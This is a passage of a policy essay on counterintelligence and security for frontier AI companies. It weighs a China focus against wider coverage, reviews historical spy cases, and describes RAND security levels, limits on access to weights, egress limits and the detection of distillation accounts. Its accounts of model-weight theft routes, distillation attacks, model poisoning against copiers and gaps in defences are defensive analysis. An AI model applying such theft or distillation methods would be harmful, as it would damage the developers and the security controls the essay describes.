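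Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. But companies that learned from published research and tested each new American model would also lag by a fairly steady amount. The pattern is therefore consistent with widespread copying but does not show how much has occurred.

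Feith compares the AI laboratories with the Manhattan Project and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies penetrated the project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and historians commonly credit the spies with saving it a year or two. The analogy shows how much spying could matter, since a year or two is more than the whole present lead in AI. It is a weaker guide to how long the damage would last, because a bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1955, whereas few people would now choose to use an AI model from 2023.

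Lyons bases his estimate of the loss on cases from other industries. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel obtained the control software of its American supplier, American Superconductor, from one of the supplier's employees. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and about two-thirds of its staff. A court later fined Sinovel $59 million. The case is strong evidence that a theft can ruin a company. Lyons also blames hackers linked to China's military for the fall of the Canadian telecoms company Nortel. But Nortel was also recovering from an accounting scandal and the collapse of the telecoms boom, so it is unclear how much spying contributed to its fall.

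According to Lyons, companies often feel the effects of a theft only years later, after a competitor has built a product and begun to win their customers. The effects of stolen model weights would come much sooner, because the thief could run them immediately.

A lead of a few months might also matter more in AI than in wind turbines, because it could grow quickly if AI research is fully automated. In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said those companies were close to doing this. The Institute for Progress, responding to the letter, found evidence of rapid progress towards automation but was much less sure how far it would speed up AI progress. The institute values the lead partly because it would give the United States time to deal with the risks and more influence in negotiations with China. For someone who expects automation to have modest effects, the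 estimated loss is smaller and the case for concentrating on China is weaker.

### How counterintelligence against one service works

Agencies usually begin by recruiting a source inside the foreign intelligence service or close to it. Officers identify people who know something useful and may have a reason to help, such as money, resentment, fear or conviction. They approach these people carefully, often abroad, and then need a safe way to stay in touch for years.

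In 1981 France began receiving documents from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that stole Western technology. He supplied about 4,000, including lists of what the Soviet Union had obtained and what it still wanted. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote that American officials used the lists to pass on faulty chips and flawed turbine designs. Outsiders have never been able to confirm how much damage these did, but Western governments expelled many of the officers Vetrov had identified.

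In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of the ministry's Jiangsu branch, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university. The FBI found out, told the company and used the engineer as a double agent, someone whom a foreign service believes it has recruited but who is really working for the other side. At the FBI's direction, the engineer kept writing to Xu, sent him material that the company had approved and agreed to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xu had also been handling a student in Chicago, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent.

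This case also depended on getting Xu out of China. American police cannot arrest a suspect in Beijing, where Alice Huang was living in November, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026).

An undercover officer can sometimes learn the same things a double agent would. Tromblay describes a federal agent who got to know a woman trying to export fighter-jet engines and a drone to China. She told the agent that her partner there was a "technology spy" who helped the Chinese military copy equipment. Lyons proposes encouraging more insiders to talk by offering money or immigration benefits to people in talent programmes and front companies.

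Feeding false information could be especially effective in AI. A Chinese company might spend weeks of computing time on a training method that looks promising but does not work, and the waste would do the most harm to a company short of chips. The false method would have to fit what the engineers already knew, so designing it would require detailed knowledge of their laboratory. It would also have to come with some genuine material to be believable. The company supplying it would need to avoid misleading its own staff.

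Some deception needs no such knowledge. Lohn mentions leaked code showing that Anthropic had a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its own, a defence that works against a copier in any country.

These operations support the claim that expertise accumulates, since one investigation can lead to another. Governments can also lose this expertise quickly. Tromblay reports that in 1992, when the FBI thought the Cold War was safely over, it moved about 300 agents from counterintelligence to violent crime.

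But accumulated expertise can be fragile. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. A government that had relied mainly on such sources to protect its AI companies would have lost most of its warning within two years. The claim about expertise is therefore a good reason to keep a strong team on China for many years, but a weaker reason to make that team the main protection for model weights.

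### Defences built for the strongest attacker

If attackers differ only in skill, a defence that stops the most skilled one also stops the rest. A company that can keep Chinese military hackers out of the servers holding its model weights should have little trouble with a criminal gang that uses the same methods less well. On this view, a company can protect itself from every attacker by planning only against China.

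The argument fails when a weaker attacker uses a different route. Strong network security would not have found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room and does not stop a North Korean from applying for a job. Attackers also differ in the risks they will take. An intelligence service that wants good relations with American companies may avoid threatening their staff, while one with less to lose may be willing to threaten them.

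Attackers may also want different things. A company worried about theft can limit how much data leaves its servers, so that copying the model's weights would take months. That limit doesn't stop an attacker who wants to damage the model and only needs to send in a few altered files.

Defences that rely on signs of a Chinese connection are the least useful against other adversaries. A company might block accounts that use Chinese payment cards, or look more closely at job applicants with ties to Chinese universities. But OpenAI has also reported distillation attempts from Russia, according to Mahmood, and a check for Chinese cards would miss them. A limit on unusual patterns of questions could catch attempts from either country.

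China is therefore a sensible standard for how strong a defence should be, as long as the company also checks for routes that China seldom uses. Most of the money would go on defences that also work against other adversaries, so the company could rank China far above every other threat and still spend rather little on measures that work only against China.

### What the proposals would pay for

Fist and colleagues propose the most concentrated approach, in which the CIA, the NSA and the FBI would set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, with one leadership, one site and shared computer systems. It would combine human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence. Its targets would include Chinese regulators, the chip industry, and AI companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems. It would try to warn officials when Chinese AI was about to become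 dangerous and when someone was evading export controls.

The same agencies would help American companies monitor their software, limit which staff see which secrets, and run operations to "track and mislead" industrial spies. The White House would set all this up through a classified memorandum. The paper describes its recommendations as low-regret, but it gives no budget for the organisation and does not say which existing work should shrink to staff it.

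They also want analysts who work on Chinese technology across the intelligence agencies to see all the raw reports. This would help the analysts connect a smuggled chip shipment with an intercepted message from a laboratory. But it would let many more people see material that might identify a source, and the CIA's losses in China are a reason for caution.

Feith's "Technology CI Mission" would pay mainly for analysis and liaison. The intelligence agencies, with the FBI and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, would identify companies that have become worth spying on and study how China is targeting them. He also proposes a lasting security agreement with the frontier laboratories. The government would supply classified warnings, help with vetting and respond quickly to incidents. The laboratories would have to meet serious standards for staff access, monitoring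 and outside suppliers.

Despite its title, Mahmood's testimony mostly recommends general security measures. The NSA's centre for AI security would coordinate a task force against distillation. The Department of War would set minimum security standards for every large AI developer, not only those with Pentagon contracts. The NSA would also run voluntary exercises in which its experts attack the laboratories as a foreign intelligence service would. Mahmood also wants legal protection for employees who report security failures.

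Mahmood gives one budget figure, suggesting $50–100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The office had received only $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Fist and colleagues ask for at least $84 million a year for the same office, but neither sum would pay for spying or counterintelligence.

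Tromblay prefers prevention to investigation because resources are limited. He would refuse visas to students from Chinese universities linked to past thefts, and give the government more power over Chinese companies that open research offices in the United States. He would also have the intelligence agencies forecast which technologies China will want next. The forecasts could make every other measure more precise with few extra resources. The visa ban is much less precise, since it would exclude many students who had done nothing wrong. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 cautioned against broad anti-China measures of this kind.

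Lohn also testified about China, but nearly all his remedies would work against any country. He wants mandatory security rules for AI developers large enough to afford them, more staff for the agencies that share warnings with companies, and more money to enforce chip controls. He also wants Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support.

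| Measure | Proposed by | Value against other states |
|---|---|---|
| Joint organisation for Chinese technology targets | Fist and colleagues | Little |
| Visa refusals for students of listed Chinese universities | Tromblay | None |
| Rewards for insiders in Chinese acquisition networks | Lyons | Little, unless Congress extended the offer |
| Finding companies that have become worth spying on | Feith | Some, though Feith would judge them by China's interests |
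| Task force against distillation | Mahmood | High |
| Security standards for AI developers | Mahmood, Feith and Lohn | High |
| NSA exercises against the laboratories | Mahmood | High, if the NSA imitates several services |

None of these authors asks the FBI to take investigators off Russian, Iranian or Saudi cases. By October 2025 the bureau had reassigned about a quarter of all its agents to immigration enforcement, and more than 40 per cent in its largest offices, according to Washington Post figures that Tromblay cites. Some of them came from counterintelligence and cybercrime. If the FBI moved those agents back, it could do more against China without doing less against anyone else.

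## What a focus on one country leaves open

Few writers have made a full case for spreading counterintelligence for AI across several adversaries. Those who want to concentrate on China rarely argue against watching other countries, and mostly say little about it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants some AI laboratories protected like nuclear facilities, mainly to keep out Chinese spies, and mentions Russia in one sentence. Much of the case for covering several adversaries has to come from the aims of other countries and from older spy cases in which the damage came from an unexpected source.

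### Other countries' aims

Russia has too few advanced chips to gain much from a stolen frontier model, so it may do better to damage one. European governments expelled more than 300 Russian operatives in 2022, and Russian military intelligence turned to freelance saboteurs recruited online, according to *U.S. Counterintelligence in the 21st Century*, an essay published by the national-security news site The Cipher Brief. The freelancers carried out arson and attacks on infrastructure. Igor D'iu may be a similar agent, since his handlers told him on Telegram that he was working for "the Motherland", according to Durns. But prosecutors accuse him of surveillance, not sabotage.

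Sabotage can also be cheap. Arnold cites Gladstone AI's 2025 report on attacks that could paralyse data centres for less than $20,000. Feith reminded Congress that in June 2025 Ukraine secretly trucked about 117 small drones deep into Russia and used them to attack strategic bombers at four airfields. He meant this as a warning about China, but the attacker in his example was the weaker country. A country like that would be near the bottom of a ranking based on the ability to steal and use American AI.

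China prepares for sabotage too, so a defence built only against China would still give some protection against sabotage. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign spent years inside American power, water and telecoms networks, and The Cipher Brief's essay describes this hidden access as a way to threaten the United States in a crisis. But the timing of the threats differs. An AI company that expects sabotage only during a war over Taiwan may guard its power supply lightly in peacetime, when a freelancer paid by Russia is more likely to attack.

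North Korea mainly wants money. Its remote workers usually collect a salary and send it home, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some of them, once discovered, had held their employers' stolen code to ransom. Stolen model weights would command a far larger ransom than ordinary code. The danger depends almost entirely on what a new remote employee can access, and a company can limit that access without knowing anything about North Korea.

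The Gulf states would probably look for training methods. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and cheap energy, and in November 2025 Washington allowed a company in each country to buy tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, but they have few engineers who have trained a frontier model. They can hire such engineers openly, though, and they would risk their chip supply if Washington caught them spying. Both are good reasons to rank them below China, but neither makes a Gulf operation easier to detect, since American companies treat Gulf investors as partners.

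A rival company wants whatever will win customers, which may be a training method or only a product plan. If the rival is American, how the FBI divides its counterintelligence work among countries makes no difference, because that work concerns foreign powers. The targeted company's own security staff have to deal with the rival.

A separate government effort against a country with a different aim is justified only if that aim leads the country to a target or method that existing defences miss, and the likely loss is large enough to justify the expense. Russian sabotage probably meets both conditions, but North Korean payroll fraud probably does not.

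### Cuba's agent in American intelligence

A country's size and wealth are a poor guide to the quality of its spies. Cuba recruited Ana Montes in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the US Justice Department. The next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied for 16 years and became a leading analyst of Cuba. The director of central intelligence gave her one of the highest awards he could confer.

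American agencies rated the Cuban service "first-rate", according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The Cubans had modelled their methods on those of the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi. They generally recruited people through ideology instead of money, so there was usually no unexplained wealth for investigators to notice.

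A colleague reported his suspicions of Montes in April 1996. A DIA investigator interviewed her that November and could not substantiate them. By 1998 the government was searching for a Cuban agent somewhere in American intelligence, and at first it thought the agent most likely worked for the CIA. An FBI supervisor later told the inspector general that the Defense Department was on his agents' list but they had not reached it yet. Rivalry between the agencies made the search harder. An Air Force investigator who briefed FBI agents on how the Defense Department worked thought they seemed overwhelmed because it was all new to them.

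The Montes case is strong evidence against ranking intelligence services by national power, but weaker evidence against concentrating on one country. The United States was working against Cuban espionage throughout her career, and much of the inspector general's criticism concerns agencies that would not cooperate. More Cuba specialists would have helped only if someone had assigned them to look at the right agency. Cuba also has no AI industry that could do much with a stolen frontier model, so its excellent intelligence service would not by itself make it a high-ranking threat to AI companies.

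The FBI arrested Montes on 21 September 2001, earlier than it had planned, because after the September 11 attacks her work was about to give her access to American war plans. The FBI was presumably worried that Cuba, which was not going to fight in Afghanistan, would pass the plans to someone who was.

### Secrets that one country passes to another

Jonathan Pollard's case raised a similar worry about a friendly country. Pollard, a civilian analyst for the US Navy, gave Israel a vast amount of classified material before his arrest in 1985. According to The Cipher Brief, this led to fears of "secondary compromise", in which a secret stolen by one country reaches another. The Soviet Union might have had an agent in the Israeli government, for example, or Israel might have traded some of the material. Public evidence has not settled whether any of it reached Moscow.

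Pollard's case is a good reason not to exempt partners from attention, but one case can't show how often stolen secrets are passed on to other countries. American officers' preoccupation with the Soviet Union probably doesn't explain why he escaped notice, either. He was arrested after a colleague reported seeing him leave work with classified papers, and the colleague didn't need to know which country would receive them to make that report.

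Model weights are well suited to resale. A thief can copy the file for almost nothing, and the countries least able to run the model have the strongest reason to sell it. Chinese companies would gain the most from the model, so China would probably be the best customer for a Russian or North Korean thief.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong effort against Chinese intelligence cuts China's chance of stealing a certain model from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent. A second state has a 5 per cent chance a year of stealing the same model and would sell it to China half the time. China's total chance of getting the model is then about 4.4 per cent a year, and more than half of that comes from the second state, which the China specialists never watched.

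The chance of a sale is probably well below one half. A buyer would struggle to check that the seller had not planted a hidden fault in the model. Both sides would have to agree on a price quickly, because newer models would soon make the stolen one less valuable. A sale is also less likely if, as Tulsi Gabbard has assessed, America's four main adversaries cooperate only selectively. A good source inside Chinese intelligence might hear of an offer, though only after the theft had happened. The possibility of resale is therefore a stronger reason to protect the weights from every thief than to build a large team for each possible seller.

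### Routes through third countries

Feith's testimony is about Beijing, but many of the routes it describes run through other places. Smugglers move restricted chips through distributors, shell companies, freight forwarders and ports in South-East Asia. Feith wants investigators to follow these networks beyond the first recipient named on a shipping form. Companies that copy American models can send questions through resellers and through routing services that connect customers to many models. A provider that blocks customers in China sees only the reseller's address.

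Ownership can be just as misleading. Feith cites Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles servers for American AI companies and has long had large operations in China. He concludes that "a company's flag alone" is not enough to determine whether its products are safe. He also describes a trailer park beside the Missouri air base that houses America's B-2 stealth bombers. The buyers purchased the park through a network of companies, and press reports and members of Congress linked the foreign owners to people with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence.

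A filter by nationality has the same weakness. Montes and Pollard were both Americans. Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was a German refugee who had become a British subject. A check for Cuban, Israeli or Soviet citizenship would have cleared all three.

This is a strong objection to crude filters but a much weaker one to specialists. Someone who has spent years studying the Ministry of State Security may know which shippers and front companies it uses, and can trace them into Singapore or Malaysia. American officials say they learned of Alice Huang's role in the Megaspeed affair through her contacts with a ministry officer, so a separate team covering Singaporean espionage would not have helped.

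Country teams work less well when one go-between serves several countries. The Cipher Brief's essay describes both Russia and China using freelancers, contractors and academic intermediaries. If the same freight forwarder moves chips to both, a China team and a Russia team may each see only part of its business, and neither may see enough to act. A team that investigates smuggling networks, whoever their customers are, would have a better chance of seeing enough.

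### When the ranking changes

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the best-known example of defenders who prepared for enemy spies and lost their secrets to an ally. The US Army designed the project's security to keep Germany, Japan and their allies from learning about the work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. Investigators typically looked harder at scientists who had recently arrived from enemy-controlled territory. They found no enemy espionage against the project during the war. The worst spying came from the Soviet Union, whose many diplomats and aid officials in the United States could run agents there.

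But the security officers were also watching the Soviet Union. By February 1943 they knew that communist employees at the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information through party members to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 investigators ended another leak at Berkeley and one at the project's Chicago laboratory, though the Soviet agent in Chicago had already collected a good deal of technical information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. The Berkeley investigations make this believable, even though it was a convenient thing to say during the Cold War.

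Counterintelligence failed at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Officers learned only after the war that David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, had passed secrets from the laboratory, and Fuchs remained free until 1950. Fuchs had arrived with the British team, and the Americans had accepted Britain's clearance of him. Both sides of the argument can use this history. The investigations at Berkeley and Chicago succeeded because the Army had not watched only its declared enemies. Yet the Soviet Union was the country that mattered most, so concentrating on it even more might have been the best policy.

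Concentrating on one country worked in another case from the same war. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) examines American efforts to learn about other countries' atomic programmes, which were foreign intelligence collection rather than counterintelligence. Those efforts focused mainly on Germany. The United States made little attempt to investigate Japan because it judged that Japan did not have the raw materials, the industry or the number of atomic scientists needed to build a bomb. In 1944 American intelligence established that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war.

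The government then dismantled much of the organisation that had done this work. Officials assumed that they had years to rebuild it before the Soviet Union could make a bomb. Their estimates were largely guesswork. They expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Houghton attributes the failure to fragmented collection, poor analysis and a lack of urgency. The earlier focus on Germany had done little harm, and an organisation kept intact after the war could have turned to the Soviet Union much sooner.

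American priorities changed within days of the attacks of September 2001. H.R. McMaster complained to Congress in July 2026 that the focus on terrorism had allowed China and Russia to expand their espionage, according to Fox News' *HR McMaster says US counterintelligence is 'way behind'*. No published figure shows how many officers stopped working on Chinese spies as a result. At the FBI, the formal change was milder than his account suggests. In 2002 the bureau ranked counterintelligence second, behind only terrorism, and most of the roughly 500 agents it planned to reassign permanently came from drug investigations. Counterintelligence may have lost most in senior officials' attention, which is harder to measure.

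The shift may also have been justified. In *Testimony From Bruce Hoffman on Reviewing the 9/11 Commission*, Hoffman acknowledged that the United States has not suffered another catastrophic terrorist attack since 2001, though he cautioned against treating that record as proof that the security system is infallible. The shift has since reversed. In May 2026, witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee that counterterrorism expertise was diminishing (The Washington Times, 2026). Two months later, McMaster told the same committee that counterintelligence had been neglected. If both warnings are right, American agencies tend to let old expertise lapse whenever a new threat arrives.

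The ranking for AI could change quickly too. If Chinese companies caught up with American ones, they would have less to gain from stealing model weights, while Russia and the Gulf states would have as much reason to steal as before. A government could prepare by keeping a few experienced people on each country and adding more when the threat from that country grew. It could do this and still spend most of the money on countering China.

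### Russia and China as a joint problem

Some American writers avoid choosing between the two largest adversaries. At the July hearing, McMaster spoke of an "axis of hostile aggressor states" centred on China and Russia, according to IANS (2026). The Cipher Brief's essay calls for a single strategy against both, but it still ranks China first, calling it a counterintelligence "superpower" and describing Russia as behind but catching up quickly.

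The essay's best argument is that Russian and Chinese methods have converged. Both countries use go-betweens, and both attack software and tools that many organisations use. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service got into more than 100 government and private networks through compromised updates to a product made by the American company SolarWinds. A frontier AI company also depends on outside software, and it needs to check updates whether the attacker is Russian or Chinese. Most of the essay's proposals, including continuous checks on staff and closer monitoring of each user's network activity, would work against either country.

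But the two services are separate targets despite their similar methods. An agency still needs separate sources in Moscow and Beijing, and the essay itself proposes bonuses to retain officers who learn Mandarin or Russian. The two governments also distrust each other. The New York Times reported in June 2025 on an internal document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which showed that one of its units called the Chinese "the enemy". American officers who assume that the two countries form a bloc might overlook chances to exploit that distrust. They might also miss operations by countries outside the bloc, such as Saudi Arabia or North Korea.

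### What coverage costs

Covering several countries divides a limited staff into teams that may be too small for some of the work. If a government splits 120 investigators equally among six countries, each team has 20. Following one suspect around the clock takes 24, in three shifts of eight people. No team could do it without borrowing from another, and two urgent cases at once would leave the teams competing for staff. If the government instead put 90 investigators on China, that team could follow three suspects at a time, but the remaining 30 could follow only one across all the other countries.

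Small teams also respond slowly because they have fewer past cases to compare a new one with. A specialist who has read hundreds of Chinese approaches may recognise a familiar cover story in an afternoon. A colleague who covers four countries may need weeks to find out whether anyone has seen it before, and by then the engineer who reported the approach may have changed jobs.

The biggest drawback of spreading officers across several countries is that they may never understand any one intelligence service well enough to disrupt it. The double-agent operation that caught Xu Yanjun depended on that kind of understanding. A thinly spread team might have warned GE Aviation about him and moved on, which would have made the company safer but left Xu free to approach another one.

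Even the American effort against China has gaps. Seth Jones, a former defence official, told the July hearing that many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying or respond to it, Defense One reported. Moving federal specialists from work on China to smaller adversaries would make those gaps harder to fill.

Shallow knowledge of a service can even be worse than none, because a government with no sources at least knows how little it knows. From 1978 to 1987 Cuba ran double agents against American intelligence, and according to the inspector general's review, the programme was highly effective. The Americans thought they had recruited Cubans who were still working for Havana. They learned the extent of the deception only when a Cuban intelligence officer defected.

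## Defences that work against any attacker

Shared defences, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights, did well in the worked example of allocation, but their effectiveness there was an assumption. Whether real defences could stop a leading state depends on how many routes of attack they close and how much disruption a company will accept.

### Ranking attackers by capability

Most later work builds on a scheme in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources and skill behind them, and described a security level (SL) to match each class.

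| Class | Typical attacks | Level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Multi-factor login, commercial security products |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Software that restricts copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
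| OC4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can run more than 100 a year | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four layers |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

The researchers also catalogued 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and bribed employees. Others include planted job candidates, compromised suppliers, eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, and military seizure. The researchers cite a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

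Specialists helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a route scored above 1 for a class, the matching level had to include a defence against it. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to states.

These scores are informed opinion and are least certain for the strongest attackers. The specialists largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but not about what states could do. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

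RAND classifies each operation by its skill and resources, whichever country runs it. A Chinese service might run a standard operation against one company and spend years on another, and the two attacks would be in different classes. A Russian operation with the same skill and money as a Chinese one would be in the same class. A company can therefore set priorities in a third way, besides concentrating on one state or covering several. It decides how strong an attack it must survive, then closes every route open to attackers of that strength. If it uses RAND's catalogue as a checklist, it is less likely to overlook a route that a weaker state prefers.

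The company's location still matters, however. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A company would find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against targets at home.

### Where companies stand in 2026

RAND's levels are still the common reference, but they cover only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to training methods and identifies 44 routes by which they could be stolen. A method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so the paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up research so that few people know a complete method.

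*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains detailed draft requirements for the top level, written with advice from former government officials and security staff at frontier companies. It also covers sabotage, research, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

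The frontier companies are well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, puts them at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. This is an outside estimate, since no public audit has measured the companies against RAND's levels, but Anthropic's own account is consistent with it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company reported more than 100 new controls and said that 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security or related jobs. It did not intend these protections to stop states that specifically target the company, or insiders working for those states.

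Such attackers were still outside the scope in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand them.

A much simpler attack had succeeded that April. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that worked on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it from an outside tip.

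OpenAI's controls include encrypting stored weights and requiring approval from several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This list doesn't show which class of attacker the company could stop. Promises about security can also be hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states, and notes that the plan sets no measurable threshold.

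Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly SL4 for any company whose models can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors do not.

### Fewer people with access to the weights

A foreign service that wants the weights can recruit someone who can copy them, or steal that person's login. Suppose attackers have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of succeeding with any given person. If 1,000 people can copy the weights, attackers have a 63 per cent chance each year of succeeding with at least one of them. If only 30 people can, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

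Anthropic also requires a second person to approve each access. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and the permission soon expires. A spy then has to recruit or deceive two people, although a busy colleague who approves every request adds little protection.

RAND's specialists disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access slows research, because engineers have to wait for permission or work through colleagues. A company can avoid much of this delay with software that lets engineers run and study a model without copying its weights, which is enough for most purposes. Training methods are harder to restrict because many more researchers need to know them.

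### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

A company can easily encrypt stored model weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. An intruder who controls the server may then be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by isolating the AI chip so that the rest of the server cannot read its memory.

In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, each chip carries a secret key from the factory, which it uses to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip receives the encrypted weights only after this proof, and decrypts them internally. It encrypts any confidential data again before sending it out. This would stop an intruder on the server, a dishonest data-centre technician or someone tapping the connections between chips.

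RAND's specialists overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, but current chips have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for isolation, and chipmakers' security plans exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several operations that the chip permits individually.

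Improving the hardware takes years, and AI companies have to influence chipmakers while a design can still change. Even a perfect design would not help if someone had altered the chip during manufacture.

### Limits on data leaving a facility

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. A company can therefore install hardware that limits how much data can leave the secure area each second. The limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software inside.

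Customers' traffic determines how low the limit can go. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 4 megabytes of text. At that limit, a thief using the whole connection could copy 2 terabytes in about six days. If the company compressed the text to a tenth of its size and reduced the limit to match, the theft would take 58 days. A thief who used only a tenth of this lower limit to avoid attention would need more than a year and a half.

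*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) recommends this approach because text generally compresses much better than weights. It also suggests that the most capable model should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer.

RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others expected severe harm and little protection. The disruption is clearest in the draft SL5 standard, under which staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The limits also do little to protect a training method, which may fit into a single message.

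### Detecting accounts that work together

Distillation extracts data through ordinary answers, so a usage limit low enough to stop it would also stop customers. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on the number of questions per login, but a developer can get around it by opening more accounts. The provider therefore has to keep usage records and link the accounts that act together. It then checks whether their combined questions look like an attempt to collect training data, and closes the accounts if they do.

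*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one that yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the copying model better at coding, hacking or biology. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, the average account had about 670 exchanges. If each exchange counts as a transcript, 15 such accounts could reach 10,000. Detection therefore has to work on small groups of accounts as well as on networks of 24,000.

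Anthropic also makes its models' answers less useful for training other models. It summarises the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and paraphrases the notes the main model writes between the steps of a task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on real transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to defeat them. One distillation case it disclosed in September involved a model from its most capable classes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

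Detection reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had chosen to leave no records. Detection will also flag some heavy users who are doing nothing wrong. But Anthropic has a reason for it beyond lost sales. The company warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

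Better detection could also lead attackers to switch methods. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as companies close the other ways to obtain a model's abilities, so stronger defences against distillation increase the need for the other three measures.

### What specialists would do first

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists on which AI security work should come first. They interviewed senior figures, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the proposals. Seven more specialists judged how difficult each would be. The researchers then ranked the proposals separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which took account of the effort required and how much others were already doing.

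| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI might attack its own host systems |
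| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Formal proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Only information sharing and risk management for AI agents are on both lists. Confidential computing and the hardware module are missing from the cost-effective list, which favours work that is easy and that few others are doing. The list is therefore useful for deciding where a small budget would go furthest, but it is a poor guide to what would stop a state. Standard terminology, for example, may be good value but would not deter a thief.

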